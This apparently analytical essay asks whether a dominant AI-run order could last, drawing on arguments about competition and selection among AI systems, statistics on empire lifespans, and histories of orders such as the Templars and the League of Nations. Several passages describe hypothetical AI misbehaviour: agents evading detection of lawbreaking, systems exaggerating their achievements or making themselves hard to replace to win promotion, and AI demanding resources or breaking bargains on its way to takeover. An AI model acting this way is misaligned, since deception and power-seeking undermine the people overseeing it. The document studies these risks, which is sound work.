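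In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a world government competent enough to last. He thinks one of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, because governments seem to become less competent as they grow and many people would resist it. A "futarchy", his own proposal for a system in which people choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them, might do better. He says a world futarchy told to preserve itself and keep its residents happy might be quite effective at preventing rivals from emerging, while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction. His prediction that a world government would soon fail therefore depends partly on its being badly run. Hanson is writing about betting markets, but very capable AI officials might overcome the same weakness.

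The AI researcher Matthew Barnett relies on Hanson's argument about rot. In an April 2024 comment on Leong's (2024) *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a forum post about a philosophy paper, he argued that cultural and evolutionary forces could shift values far from where they started, even if people had aligned their AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, replied that groups in power could now be immortal. Barnett doubted that any group would keep roughly the same form and power over a very long period without changing, dying or rotting. He thinks AGI could make some kinds of lock-in more likely, but he is sceptical of the most extreme scenarios.

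Barnett's main reason for thinking a dominant AI might lose power is that civilisation has never had much central control over its values. That is a fair description of the past. A medieval king, for example, could punish heretics but could not choose what the next generation would find convincing. It may not apply to a state that trains most of the minds in its territory, because such a state might be able to choose this.

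### Competition between AI systems

Outside rivals are a separate threat, and some people who take lock-in seriously admit they may not have an answer to it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in human history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. He counts the claim about stability among the weakest points of his case, saying he has not defended it thoroughly and relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

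Karnofsky thinks technology could deal with most of what has unsettled past governments, but he is less sure that it would stop societies from attacking one another. A government with complete control at home might still have to keep changing to match its neighbours' weapons. This pressure could fade if war became so damaging that every power avoided it. Even without lock-in, Karnofsky would consider the century exceptionally important, since it could be humanity's last chance to influence how control passes to beings very unlike us.

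Competition could change the values of AI systems without any war. Hendrycks (2023) gives an early version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three conditions. Armies, companies and individuals will want different systems, developers will base new systems on old ones, and customers will prefer whatever works best.

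If one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells its agents never to get caught, the second company's agents have more options. They will therefore tend to make more money, and competitors will be tempted to copy them. Agents that deceive people or gather power could spread in the same way, even if nobody set out to build them. Hendrycks expects the most influential AI systems to be selfish, in the sense that they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others.

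He bases the argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term measures selection and is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures how much the copies differ from the originals.

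Suppose that 1 per cent of AI systems prioritise gaining influence over following their instructions, and that these systems leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others. Even if copying never changes a system's values, the influence-seeking systems become a majority after 49 generations, which would take less than a year if developers released a new generation every week. Perfect copying is therefore not enough to preserve a population's values while its members compete.

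A dominant power could change this by deciding which systems were copied. If it copied only its stored original, or destroyed every system that sought influence, the first term would no longer favour influence-seeking. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could "thwart natural selection". His argument therefore gives much less reason to expect change after one power becomes dominant than before.

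But selection could return inside the dominant power's own organisation. If the dominant power let its AI systems learn on the job and promoted the ones with the best results, a system could win promotion by exaggerating its achievements or making itself hard to replace. The dominant power could prevent this by always going back to the original version of the system, but it would then lose much of what its systems had learned.

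Competition does not necessarily prevent lock-in, either. Hanson notes that in a stable universe, competition might eventually make the "fittest" values the most common. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy full of digital beings that do little except strive for resources. No single ruler would last there, but the galaxy's general character would be predictable, so it would count as locked in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*.

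### What turnover among leading models shows

The lead in AI development has changed hands several times in recent years. Some developers also release open models, which anyone can download and run. These lag behind the best closed models, but they limit how long a leading company can keep an ability to itself.

The fact that AI companies overtake one another tells us little about whether a dominant AI system would keep its power. Companies can do this because they are free to buy chips, hire researchers and train new models, and a dominant power could forbid all of that. Hendrycks describes how Internet Explorer lost its position even though Microsoft's monopoly had given it a large advantage. It worked badly with newer websites, users moved to other browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. But Microsoft, unlike a dominant power, could not use force to stop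 people from downloading Chrome.

Turnover is better evidence about whether any AI system will become dominant in the first place. It somewhat supports Hanson's scepticism about "foom", a scenario in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. Barnett similarly argues that being very intelligent may not help an AI much to take over a world full of other intelligent systems, just as inventing a gun doesn't make someone very powerful if everybody else can have guns too.

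Short leads could matter more in future. If AI made research ten times faster, a two-month lead would equal well over a year of progress at the old pace. Rivals would speed up too, but they might not have time to respond to a decisive weapon. A government could also become dominant without building the best model, by seizing the companies that built it or making an agreement with other powers.

### Where the two sides disagree

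The case for permanent rule depends on three disputed assumptions: that AI systems would have stable goals, that there would be no serious rivals, and that someone would want to entrench a particular order.

Barnett's doubts about motive come from economic models of war. Rational groups usually prefer a bargain to a fight, even when their aims are completely different, because fighting is risky and destroys things both sides want. Barnett therefore expects AI systems and people to trade and compromise by default. An AI that accepted such a bargain might never become dominant.

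Wei Dai replied that bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win a war. An AI that thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning may demand about 99 per cent of the resources at stake, while people who think they have a 50 per cent chance may refuse less than half, so no division would satisfy both. People would also have little assurance that a stronger AI would honour the agreement later. Barnett accepts that such a war is plausible but does not think it is the most likely outcome.

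The dispute over stable goals is partly technical, and better experiments could help settle it. It matters most for whether the founders' values would survive, because a change in an AI ruler's values does not by itself end its rule. If the Administrator gradually came to care about something other than the weapons ban, the states that built it would lose their influence over the treaty, but the Administrator would still control the inspectors and the drones.

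Whether a dominant AI stays in power depends largely on its rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution that already has overwhelming military and economic strength, while Hanson doubts that any power will get that far ahead. If Hanson is right, competitors can exploit every mistake an AI ruler makes. An AI government far ahead of its rivals could rule badly and survive many mistakes, and it might lose power only when its own systems stopped working.

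## How long have dominant powers lasted in the past?

No AI system has held dominant power, so nobody can measure how quickly such power ends. Several studies have used historians' dates for empires and states to estimate their hazard rate, which is the chance that one of a given age will soon end. Most found that the rate stayed level or rose with age.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

Suppose a thousand states begin in the same year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given year. About 990 are left after one year, 980 after two, and 366 after a hundred. A graph of how many are left at each age is called a survival curve. The number of states ending each year declines only because fewer remain, since each survivor still has a 1 per cent chance of ending that year.

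For a constant yearly hazard *r*, the chance of lasting *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = e⁻ʳᵗ

With a hazard of 0.01, the chance of lasting a hundred years is 36.8 per cent. This is slightly above the earlier figure because the formula spreads the risk continuously over each year. The mean lifetime is 1/*r*, or 100 years. The half-life, the time by which half the states have ended, is (ln 2)/*r*, or 69 years. The mean is longer than the half-life because a few states last a very long time.

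If a state's hazard, meaning its risk of ending at any given moment, stays constant as it ages, statisticians call its survival "memoryless". A state that has stood for 500 years is then as likely to survive another century as one that began yesterday. If the hazard changes with age, the chance of surviving to a given age is e raised to minus the hazard accumulated up to that age.

Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* uses animals to illustrate how a civilization's hazard, its risk of ending at a given age, might vary over time. Most people in rich countries survive to late middle age and then die at an increasing rate, so their hazard rises. House sparrows die at the same rate at every age, so their hazard is constant. Clams lose almost all their young, but the few that grow up are fairly safe, so their hazard falls. A very long-lasting AI-run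 order would need a hazard that falls with age, like a clam's, or one that starts extremely low.

### Whether empires age

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. Their lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of 220 years, which implies that an empire had about a 0.45 per cent chance of ending in any given year, regardless of its age. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints his data. The durations run from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia to 1,000 for Elam, in what is now Iran, and 21 of the 41 empires lasted 130 years or less.

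Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found a similar result in a larger sample of 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean life was 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. This is close to what a constant hazard would produce, which is a standard deviation equal to the mean and a median of about 207. A statistical test found no significant evidence against a constant hazard (p = 0.71), though Ciliberti acknowledges that this doesn't prove the hazard was constant. The test is also more lenient than the p-value suggests, because he estimated the mean of the theoretical curve from the same data.

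The fit is worst for the longest-lived empires. With a mean lifespan of 298 years, the expected number of empires lasting 2,000 years in a sample of 168 is only about 0.2, but Ciliberti lists two that lasted roughly that long, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of south India. A few powers may have been unusually durable, or their dates may be wrong.

Harper also found a constant risk of 0.35 per cent a year among 87 civilisations. That implies a half-life of about 198 years, not the 82 he gives. His result adds little to Arbesman's, because his data come from a list that Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, based partly on Arbesman's work.

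Scheffer and colleagues (2023) disagree with Arbesman. Their paper, *The vulnerability of aging states*, covers 324 premodern states and finds that the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. They found the same pattern among 291 polities in Seshat, a separate historical database, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). The risk rises much less with age for states than for people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

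Arbesman's sample may have been too small to reveal ageing. The table compares two invented cases, one with a constant yearly hazard of 0.35 per cent and one in which the hazard rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent over 200 years and then stays there.

| Age in years | Share surviving with a constant hazard | Share surviving with a rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 80% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
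| 400 | 25% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.4% |

About 29 of 41 empires would reach age 100 in the first case and about 33 in the second. Chance could easily produce a gap of four. Among 324 states, the gap would be about 30, which chance would rarely produce. Ciliberti's test could miss a difference of this size even with 168 empires.

The two kinds of list may also measure age from different points. A state usually exists before it becomes an empire, and Ciliberti's model suggests that his empires had already been growing for about a generation when his records begin. If young states are safer, a list of empires would leave out some of their safest years.

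If Arbesman is right, a power's age doesn't predict its risk of collapse, so an AI-run order that had survived fifty years would be as likely to collapse in the next year as a new one. If Scheffer and colleagues are right, those fifty years might be misleading, because the order would still be young, and young powers are less likely to collapse. The two findings differ much less about powers older than 200 years. Both imply a roughly constant risk from then on, and neither shows the continuing fall in risk that an order would need to last forever.

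Scheffer's team has not established why states age. One sign of ageing is slower recovery from each shock. *Resilience* gives the example of the Pueblo maize farmers in what is now the south-western United States, who went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. Growing inequality, quarrels within the elite and damage to farmland could all contribute to ageing. Loyal AI systems might not compete for political office, but they could still exhaust the resources they depended on.

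Some governments follow neither pattern. *Cliophysics*, a statistical study of African polities, describes countries where the risk of political change starts high, falls, and then rises again as the government loses legitimacy. A new AI-run order might also be vulnerable early on, before its opponents gave up or joined it.

### Size and rivals

The most dominant states did not last longest in the computer simulation of Old World states described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which suggests that rivals were not the main danger to them. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapsed from within after their elites ran out of opportunities, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few neighbours strong enough to invade them, but all of them eventually collapsed from within.

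The simulation is weak evidence about real empires because its rules included the mechanism of internal collapse. It does show how a power could defeat every rival without lasting much longer.

Size is also a poor guide to how long a power has left. Ciliberti measured each empire by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half, then stayed at that size until they suddenly fell. Those that lasted longer shrank over roughly the last fifth of their existence, but were still near their average size at the end. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits one curve of rise, peak and decline to many empires. Ciliberti's results suggest that the decline phase occurs mainly in long-lived empires.

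### From a thousand years to a million

Arbesman's mean of 220 years implies that an empire has about a 1 in 220 chance of ending in any given year. At that rate, its chance of lasting a thousand years is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ᐟ²²⁰, or about 1 per cent. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 10⁻¹⁹⁷⁴, which is effectively zero.

To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, a power would need a hazard of

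*r* = −ln(0.9)/1,000,000 ≈ 0.000000105 a year

That is about one in 9.5 million, or 43,000 times lower than Arbesman's figure. To reach that level, a power that began with an ordinary empire's hazard would have to halve it between fifteen and sixteen times. "Lock-in escape velocity" assumes this kind of repeated improvement.

As with Sandberg's dictators, though, an average can hide a few exceptional cases. Suppose that 99 per cent of powers have Arbesman's hazard and the other 1 per cent have an annual hazard of one in a million. After a thousand years, about half of the surviving powers would be exceptional ones. The average hazard among survivors would have halved, even though no power had become safer. A random sample of 41 powers would have a 66 per cent chance of including no exceptional ones.

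Arbesman's list therefore neither rules out nor supports a rare kind of power that lasts for millions of years. Even Elam and the Pandyan dynasty lasted only about 2,000 years on the most generous dating. Anyone who expects an AI-run order to last far longer has to argue from how it would work, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do when they describe machines that can be copied and reset.

### What counts as an end

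These estimates depend on when each power ended, which is often a matter of judgement. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the data behind the study by Scheffer and colleagues. The dataset covers more than 440 states. Kemp defines a state as a centralised institution that imposes rules on the people of a territory and takes resources from them by force. His end dates mark any major change in a state's form, functions or independence, so Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an end, as can a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another.

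A coup of that kind ends the old ruling family's control, but most of its officials may keep their jobs. Kemp's team also made a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts MOROS, advises researchers to test their findings on both versions. It also warns that many of the listed ends were not collapses.

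Choices like these matter most for the longest-lived powers. Rome lasted 400 years on Arbesman's list and just over a thousand on Ciliberti's. Elam lasted 1,000 years on Arbesman's list and about 2,000 on Ciliberti's, and Kemp left it out because of doubts about its dates or whether it was a state. He also left out Venice, another of Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires. Removing Elam from Arbesman's data would lower the mean lifespan from about 215 years (before rounding) to 196.

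The surviving records may also be biased. Small states that fell quickly may have left no trace, which would make the average lifespan look too long. Leaving out states that still exist, because they have no end date, makes it look too short. The University of Exeter quotes Scheffer's view that modern societies are not immune to what brought premodern states down, but this is a judgement that his data can't confirm, because he and his colleagues studied only premodern states.

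Rulers are replaced much more often than the institutions they run. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. A reign therefore had about a 7 per cent chance of ending in any given year, some fifteen times the figure for Arbesman's empires. In Rome, 43 of 69 emperors died violently, according to a count cited in *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020), but the empire kept collecting taxes under their successors. States can also outlast their constitutions, as France has, now in its fifth republic, and an international body can close and pass its work to a successor, as the League of Nations did.

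An AI system would not age, so how long empires lasted would be a better guide to its prospects than how long emperors lived. But Rome could lose an emperor and still have its tax collectors. If one AI system both ruled and collected taxes, a single fault might stop it from doing either.

### How long an effect makes a difference

The same mathematics applies to what a power leaves behind. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney uses it to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions could affect the very distant future. A sceptic might object that the effects of almost any action fade too soon for this to be true.

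Tarsney imagines that someone puts the world into a better state than it would otherwise have been in. Later events, which he calls "exogenous nullifying events", could cancel this difference. Negative events destroy the better state, while positive events would have brought it about even if nobody had acted earlier. If such events happen at a constant combined rate *r*, the chance that the action still makes a difference after *t* years is e⁻ʳᵗ.

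Suppose the treaty courts that the Administrator left behind have a 0.3 per cent chance each year of closing for good. Suppose also that, without the Administrator, the states would have had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of setting up lasting courts themselves. The courts have a half-life of about 231 years. The difference the Administrator made has a half-life of only about 87 years, because either event would end it and the combined rate is 0.8 per cent a year. Historians who looked only at how long the courts survived would overestimate how long the Administrator's influence lasted.

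Tarsney then compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing human extinction would, on his deliberately cautious assumptions, raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. If people never leave the solar system, the expected benefit of the research after those thousand years is

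*pv* ∫ e⁻ʳᵗ d*t* ≈ *pv*/*r*

*p* is the change in probability and *v* is the value of civilisation per year, which he puts at 6 billion years of healthy life. The approximation holds if nullifying events are frequent enough that the effect will probably fade before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Multiplying *p* by *v* gives 0.00012, so the research does more good than the health programmes only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year. If people settle other stars, the future grows more valuable as they spread, and the threshold for *r* rises to about 0.000135.

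Arbesman's hazard for empires is about 34 times the higher threshold and nearly 400,000 times the lower one. The comparison is loose, because empires fall far more easily than humanity dies out. The comparison is more relevant to people who hope to do good by founding an institution, since institutions may be about as fragile as empires. But if the money changed the probability 5,000 times as much and each future year were worth 100 times as much, the threshold for a civilisation confined to the solar system would rise to 0.006 a year, above Arbesman's figure.

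Tarsney keeps *r* constant partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring longtermism. Many people expect the risk of catastrophe to decline once humanity gets through the present dangerous period. He replies that hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the risks that most worry people today, so new risks may replace the ones people overcome.

But he thinks using a single value of *r* would be a mistake. Even a small chance that nullifying events are extremely rare largely determines the result, much as the exceptional powers eventually make up most of the survivors in the earlier example. Allowing for this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism, but much of the expected benefit then comes from unlikely futures in which effects last extraordinarily long.

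## What became of cross-border orders after they fell?

Transnational orders are organisations or systems of rules that exercise authority across several states or peoples. They are good cases for studying what people did with a power's buildings, officials and rules after it fell, which the date of its fall does not show. A conqueror may take the whole of an empire, but when a transnational order falls, each ruler decides what to do with the part on his own land, so one organisation can end in several ways at once.

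The table compares six cross-border orders. The Templars, Hospitallers and Teutonic Knights were military orders founded during the Crusades. The Jesuits are a Catholic order of teachers and missionaries, the Hanseatic League was an association of northern European trading towns, and the League of Nations preceded the United Nations (UN).

| Order | How it lost control | Force | Property | Staff | Rules | Name and memory |
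|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templars | Arrests in France in 1307; papal suppression in 1312 | Broke up | Mostly to the Hospitallers; in Portugal and Valencia to new orders | Some executed; others pensioned or in new orders | Lapsed; the new orders followed a Castilian order's rule | Place names and legends of secret survival |
| Hospitallers | Napoleon seized Malta in 1798 | Forts and ships to France | Malta and many estates lost | Scattered, then regrouped in Rome | Still in use, with revisions | The Order of Malta |
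| Teutonic Order | Its grand master made Prussia a secular duchy in 1525 | Many knights in Prussia became the duke's vassals | Prussia to the duke; German estates stayed with the order | Divided between the two | Continued outside Prussia | A small Catholic order |
| Jesuits | Papal suppression in 1773 | No army | Mostly to governments | Many became ordinary priests; about 200 carried on in Russia | Survived in Russia; in force worldwide again from 1814 | The same society, restored |
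| Hanseatic League | Towns stopped taking part; last general diet in 1669 | Towns kept their own ships | Three towns kept trading houses abroad | Very few common officials | Trading privileges lapsed | "Hanseatic" in city names |
| League of Nations | Major powers left or ignored it; dissolved in 1946 | None of its own | Buildings and archives to the UN | About 200 officials to the UN | Court, mandates and technical treaties to UN bodies | Remembered mainly as a failure |

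None of the six organisations was dominant as an AI system might be. Popes could dissolve the religious orders, towns could leave the Hanseatic League, and governments could defy the League of Nations. The Hospitallers and the Teutonic Knights ruled territories but had powerful neighbours. The six histories are therefore a poor guide to whether a dominant AI would fall. They are more useful for showing how people divide up an organisation that can no longer stop them.

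### The Templars' heirs

The Templars and Hospitallers were religious orders whose members took monastic vows and fought. Gifts of land across Europe paid for their castles in the Holy Land, and both orders moved their headquarters to Cyprus after the Mamluk rulers of Egypt captured Acre in 1291. *Hospital and Temple* (Luttrell, 2025) explains why only the Hospitallers lasted. They invaded Rhodes in 1306 and held its main town by August 1309, which gave them a defensible island from which to fight the Turks. The Templars still hoped to recover Jerusalem. In 1302 they lost many men on Ruad, an islet off the Syrian coast, after waiting in vain for the Mongols to join a campaign.

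King Philip IV of France arrested the Templars in his kingdom in October 1307. Luttrell thinks Philip was trying to weaken the papacy and win control of crusading and its taxes, and that the Templars were caught up in this struggle almost by accident. Pope Clement V and the Hospitallers helped to rescue each other from the king, but this meant giving up the Templars. Clement suppressed the order in March 1312. Its last master, Jacques de Molay, died at the stake two years later.

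In May 1312 Clement gave the Hospitallers most of the Templars' property. He explained in the bull *Ad providam* that more resources would help the Hospitallers fight the enemies of the faith more energetically. He had abolished the Templars but still wanted their work done, and the Hospitallers were a similar order that could do it. Molay had rejected a merger of the two orders, but Luttrell regards the transfer as in many ways a partial union.

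The grant alone did not give the Hospitallers possession of the estates. In England the king and barons wanted the estates for themselves, and the Hospitallers needed an act of Parliament in 1324 to support their claim. The bull exempted Castile, Aragon, Portugal and Majorca, whose kings wanted a say. *The Temple Order's Property During the Proces and After Its Suppression* (Sans i Travé, 2018) describes a long dispute between King Jaume II and the papacy before the Hospitallers received the estates in Catalonia. In Valencia, Jaume insisted on a new order, Montesa, and endowed it with Hospitaller lands as well as Templar ones, so the Hospitallers lost land there as a result of the Templars' fall. Philip gained less than historians once supposed, according to Luttrell, though nobody can calculate how much.

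Some former Templars also joined the Hospitallers. A Hospitaller statute of 1320, which Luttrell prints, required anyone running one of the order's houses to have served five full years, and years in the Temple counted. The Hospitallers evidently expected some former Templars to hold office among them, but the statute doesn't show how many did.

Continuity was greatest in Portugal. Rossi Vairo (2016), in *The dissolution of the Order of the Temple*, found in the archives that the transition was much more complicated than the seamless change of name described in popular accounts. King Dinis first tried to secure the Templars' property for the crown, and held an inquiry in 1314 to prove his rights over it. When that failed, he negotiated with the pope for a new Order of Christ, which the Portuguese presented as a "reform" of the Temple. The order received the castles and towns in 1319, and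 Dinis had to settle for revenues from them. The last Templar master in Portugal was one of the new order's commanders when he died.

Portuguese kings annexed the mastership of the Order of Christ in 1551, more than two centuries after Dinis had failed to get the property. After a civil war in the 1830s, the government confiscated monastic property, including the order's headquarters at Tomar and 450 estates, according to the old Catholic encyclopedia on New Advent. The order had owned Templar land for about 515 years, while the Temple itself had lasted less than 200. It survives as a decoration.

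### Orders that found shelter

The Jesuits survived abolition because one government ignored it. Portugal, France and Spain expelled them between 1759 and 1767, then pressed the papacy to abolish the order everywhere. Pope Clement XIV dissolved it in July 1773, when it had more than 20,000 members. Governments took its property, and Poland–Lithuania used what it took to fund a national education commission that kept on many former Jesuits as teachers.

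The pope's decree suppressing the Jesuits took effect in each place only when local authorities published it. Catherine II of Russia had just annexed part of Poland–Lithuania, along with about 200 Jesuits whose schools served her new Catholic subjects. She was Orthodox, owed the pope no obedience and wanted the schools, so she forbade publication. In 1780 the Jesuits in Russia began training novices again. Pope Pius VII approved the Russian branch in 1801 and restored the order worldwide in 1814.

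The novices in Russia mattered because the suppression lasted 41 years, and a Jesuit aged 25 in 1773 would have been 66 at the restoration. Had the society not survived in Russia, it would have had to rebuild from its written constitutions and old men's memories. Instead, the restored society had members who had never stopped living by its rules, though it did not recover most of its old colleges and estates.

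An AI system might need less shelter than that. If a single country refused to delete its copy, someone with suitable machines could in principle restart the system centuries later, even if it had recruited no one in the meantime.

The Hospitallers moved repeatedly. The Ottomans forced them out of Rhodes in 1522, and Emperor Charles V gave them Malta in 1530. Revolutionary France confiscated their French estates in 1792, and Napoleon took Malta in 1798 on his way to Egypt. Tsar Paul I then sheltered some of the knights and had himself proclaimed grand master, although he was married and not Catholic. Britain agreed in 1802 to return Malta to the order but kept it. The order settled in Rome in 1834.

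The Order of Malta survives with no territory beyond a few buildings, yet it issues passports, exchanges ambassadors with more than a hundred states and runs medical services in many countries. It has been without Malta for almost as long as it ruled there. Its original work was caring for sick pilgrims in Jerusalem, so it still had work to do after it lost its warships. The Templars had no hospital work to continue when the crusades failed.

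In Prussia, the grand master of the Teutonic Order ended the order's rule himself. The order conquered the region in the thirteenth century but later lost its western half to Poland. Albert of Brandenburg-Ansbach, who became grand master in 1511, sought advice from Martin Luther and converted to Lutheranism. In 1525 he did homage to the king of Poland, who made him hereditary duke of the remaining territory. Many of the knights stayed as landowners under him.

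Albert, the grand master of the Teutonic Order, personally kept control of Prussia in 1525 when the order lost it. The order could no longer choose his successor, discipline him or spend his taxes. The head of an organisation that ruled through AI could do something similar by dissolving the organisation and keeping its AI systems.

The knights outside Prussia rejected what Albert had done. The emperor outlawed him in 1532, but nobody enforced the sentence. The order kept its estates in Germany until Napoleon abolished it there in 1809, and the Habsburgs then preserved it in Austria. It has kept its name and vows, and since 1929 it has been an order of priests, with associated nuns and lay members. The duchy Albert made from the order's Prussian territory passed to the rulers of Brandenburg in 1618 and became a kingdom in 1701.

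### A league that faded

The Hanseatic League has no comparable end date. At its height it ran trading stations from London to Novgorod, and it won a war against Denmark in 1370. But it had no permanent treasury or army for anyone to capture. The ships and soldiers belonged to the towns, which met at occasional diets and often ignored what the diets decided.

The Hanseatic League faded because territorial states became better at protecting merchants and favouring their own. Ivan III of Moscow closed the league's station at Novgorod in 1494, and Elizabeth I expelled its merchants from their London premises in 1598. Only nine towns attended the last general diet in 1669, and the members never voted to dissolve the league.

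Lübeck, Hamburg and Bremen kept using the Hanseatic name and looking after the League's common property. They sold the London premises in the 1850s and a large trading house in Antwerp in 1862, almost two hundred years after the League had stopped making decisions. Hamburg and Bremen are still officially Hanseatic cities, but they no longer have any authority in Bergen or Bruges.

Lübeck's town law outlasted the Hanseatic League. Many towns around the Baltic had adopted it, and it still applied to private disputes in some places until Germany's national civil code replaced it in 1900. Each town's own courts enforced the law, so it did not depend on the league.

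### The League of Nations

The states that won the First World War set up the League of Nations to prevent another. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) traces how the League lost what authority it had. The United States never joined. Japan and Germany withdrew in 1933, and Italy in 1937. Even Britain and France dealt secretly with Italy outside the League. On the day Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the League's secretary-general was planting trees on its lawn in Geneva. The League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland.

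The League of Nations was still operating during the Second World War, although many of its staff had left for Princeton, Montreal, London and Washington. The founders of the UN created a new organisation, even though reviving the League might have been simpler. They wanted a fresh start, the Soviet Union was hostile to the body that had expelled it, and the United States Senate had refused to ratify the treaty that created the League. League officials who attended the San Francisco conference in 1945 had no assigned seats.

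The UN Charter does not mention the League of Nations, but the UN's founders reused much of it. Dijkstra and Debre report that the UN took over League assets including buildings, furniture, books, archives and some capital. About 200 League officials went to work for the UN, and the founders based its Economic and Social Council on a 1939 League report.

The United Nations took over the League of Nations' functions selectively. The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) recognised that many treaties gave the League duties that someone might have to continue. The Assembly was willing in principle to take over technical and non-political work, but it first wanted to examine which UN body should do what. It promised only to consider requests to take on political powers. Drug control and the suppression of trafficking therefore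 passed to the UN more easily than the League's role in keeping the peace, for which the UN created a Security Council with different members and powers.

The League's court in The Hague became the International Court of Justice. It was legally a new court, but it had almost the same statute, and treaties that had sent disputes to the old court now sent them to the new one.

The League's mandates, former German and Ottoman territories that member states governed under its supervision, were harder to pass on. At its final session, the League's Assembly adopted the *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), recalling that the well-being of the peoples in them was a "sacred trust of civilization". Most of the remaining mandates became UN trust territories, but South Africa refused to hand over South West Africa. In 1950 the International Court advised that South Africa's duties under the mandate still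 applied, even though the League no longer existed. South Africa disagreed, and the territory became independent as Namibia only in 1990.

### Twenty-six organisations that ended

These cases are famous, and an organisation that left nothing behind is less likely to become famous. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, reduce this problem by starting from a list of 534 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815. They class 153 as major because each had at least half of all existing states as members, strong institutions such as a court, or at least fifty employees. Twenty-six of the 153 had ended.

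The researchers gave each of the 26 organisations two scores out of three. The first measures legal and institutional continuity, with a point each if another body took over the functions for most of the same members, kept a similar structure, or had a legal link to the old organisation. The second measures continuity of assets, with a point each if a successor inherited some property, inherited a substantial share of the staff, or inherited everything automatically. Other institutions fully replaced nine of the organisations and partly replaced twelve. The remaining five scored zero on both measures.

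New organisations most often replaced old ones fully when the two had similar members, as when the World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. When the leading states changed, as they did between the League and the UN, the new organisation usually took only parts of the old one. The five that vanished mostly depended on one powerful country. The Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's military and economic organisations, ended as the Soviet Union collapsed, and their members had little wish to continue without it.

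An organisation can also return because the problem it was meant to solve persists. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and closed in 1952. The United States, which had paid more than half its costs, wanted a much smaller organisation, and the new UN High Commissioner for Refugees began with a budget of $300,000 and no camps or ships to run. The first commissioner insisted that his office was not a successor. But many refugees remained, and the office almost immediately had to develop its own operations.

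An organisation that inherits from another can choose which parts to take. When the European Union took over the defence functions of the Western European Union, it accepted only two specialised agencies and three secretariat officials. It then set up a military staff and an assembly of parliamentarians that resembled the ones it had declined to take over. UNESCO took the archives of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics but refused its personnel.

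The Templars fit this pattern fairly well. The Hospitallers continued the Templars' kind of warfare and had a legal grant, but kept their own structure. They received much, but not all, of the Templars' property, and it is uncertain how many Templars joined them. The Temple would score roughly two points for legal and institutional continuity and one for assets, the same as the Refugee Organization and the Western European Union.

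The count of 21 out of 26 probably overstates how much the old organisations mattered. Dijkstra and colleagues treat a headquarters in the same city as a sign of continuity, even if the successor used different offices. More importantly, they award a point whenever another body does the same job for similar members, but states might have created that body anyway. By Tarsney's reasoning, an organisation's influence is only what would have been different without it.

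The International Institute of Agriculture clearly affected where the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is based. The institute worked in Rome from 1905 and fell dormant during the Second World War. The FAO's founders wanted to keep their distance from it because of its links with Fascist Italy, and the FAO started in Washington. But it moved to Rome in 1951, after Italy offered a building, even though two-thirds of its staff refused to go. Dijkstra and colleagues attribute the choice of city to the old institute. By contrast, some other body would surely have collected farming statistics if the institute had never existed.

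Major international organisations do not often die without a direct legal replacement. Dijkstra and Debre find that 10 per cent have done so, compared with 33 per cent of minor ones. None of the eleven that had many members, many staff and strong institutions had done so. Replacing a big organisation is expensive, its assets can serve new purposes, and its officials can look for new tasks for it or resist closure. NATO did much of this after the Cold War. But all these organisations existed because governments had agreed to them, so they provide little evidence about bodies that a dominant power forces on people.

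### What separated the outcomes

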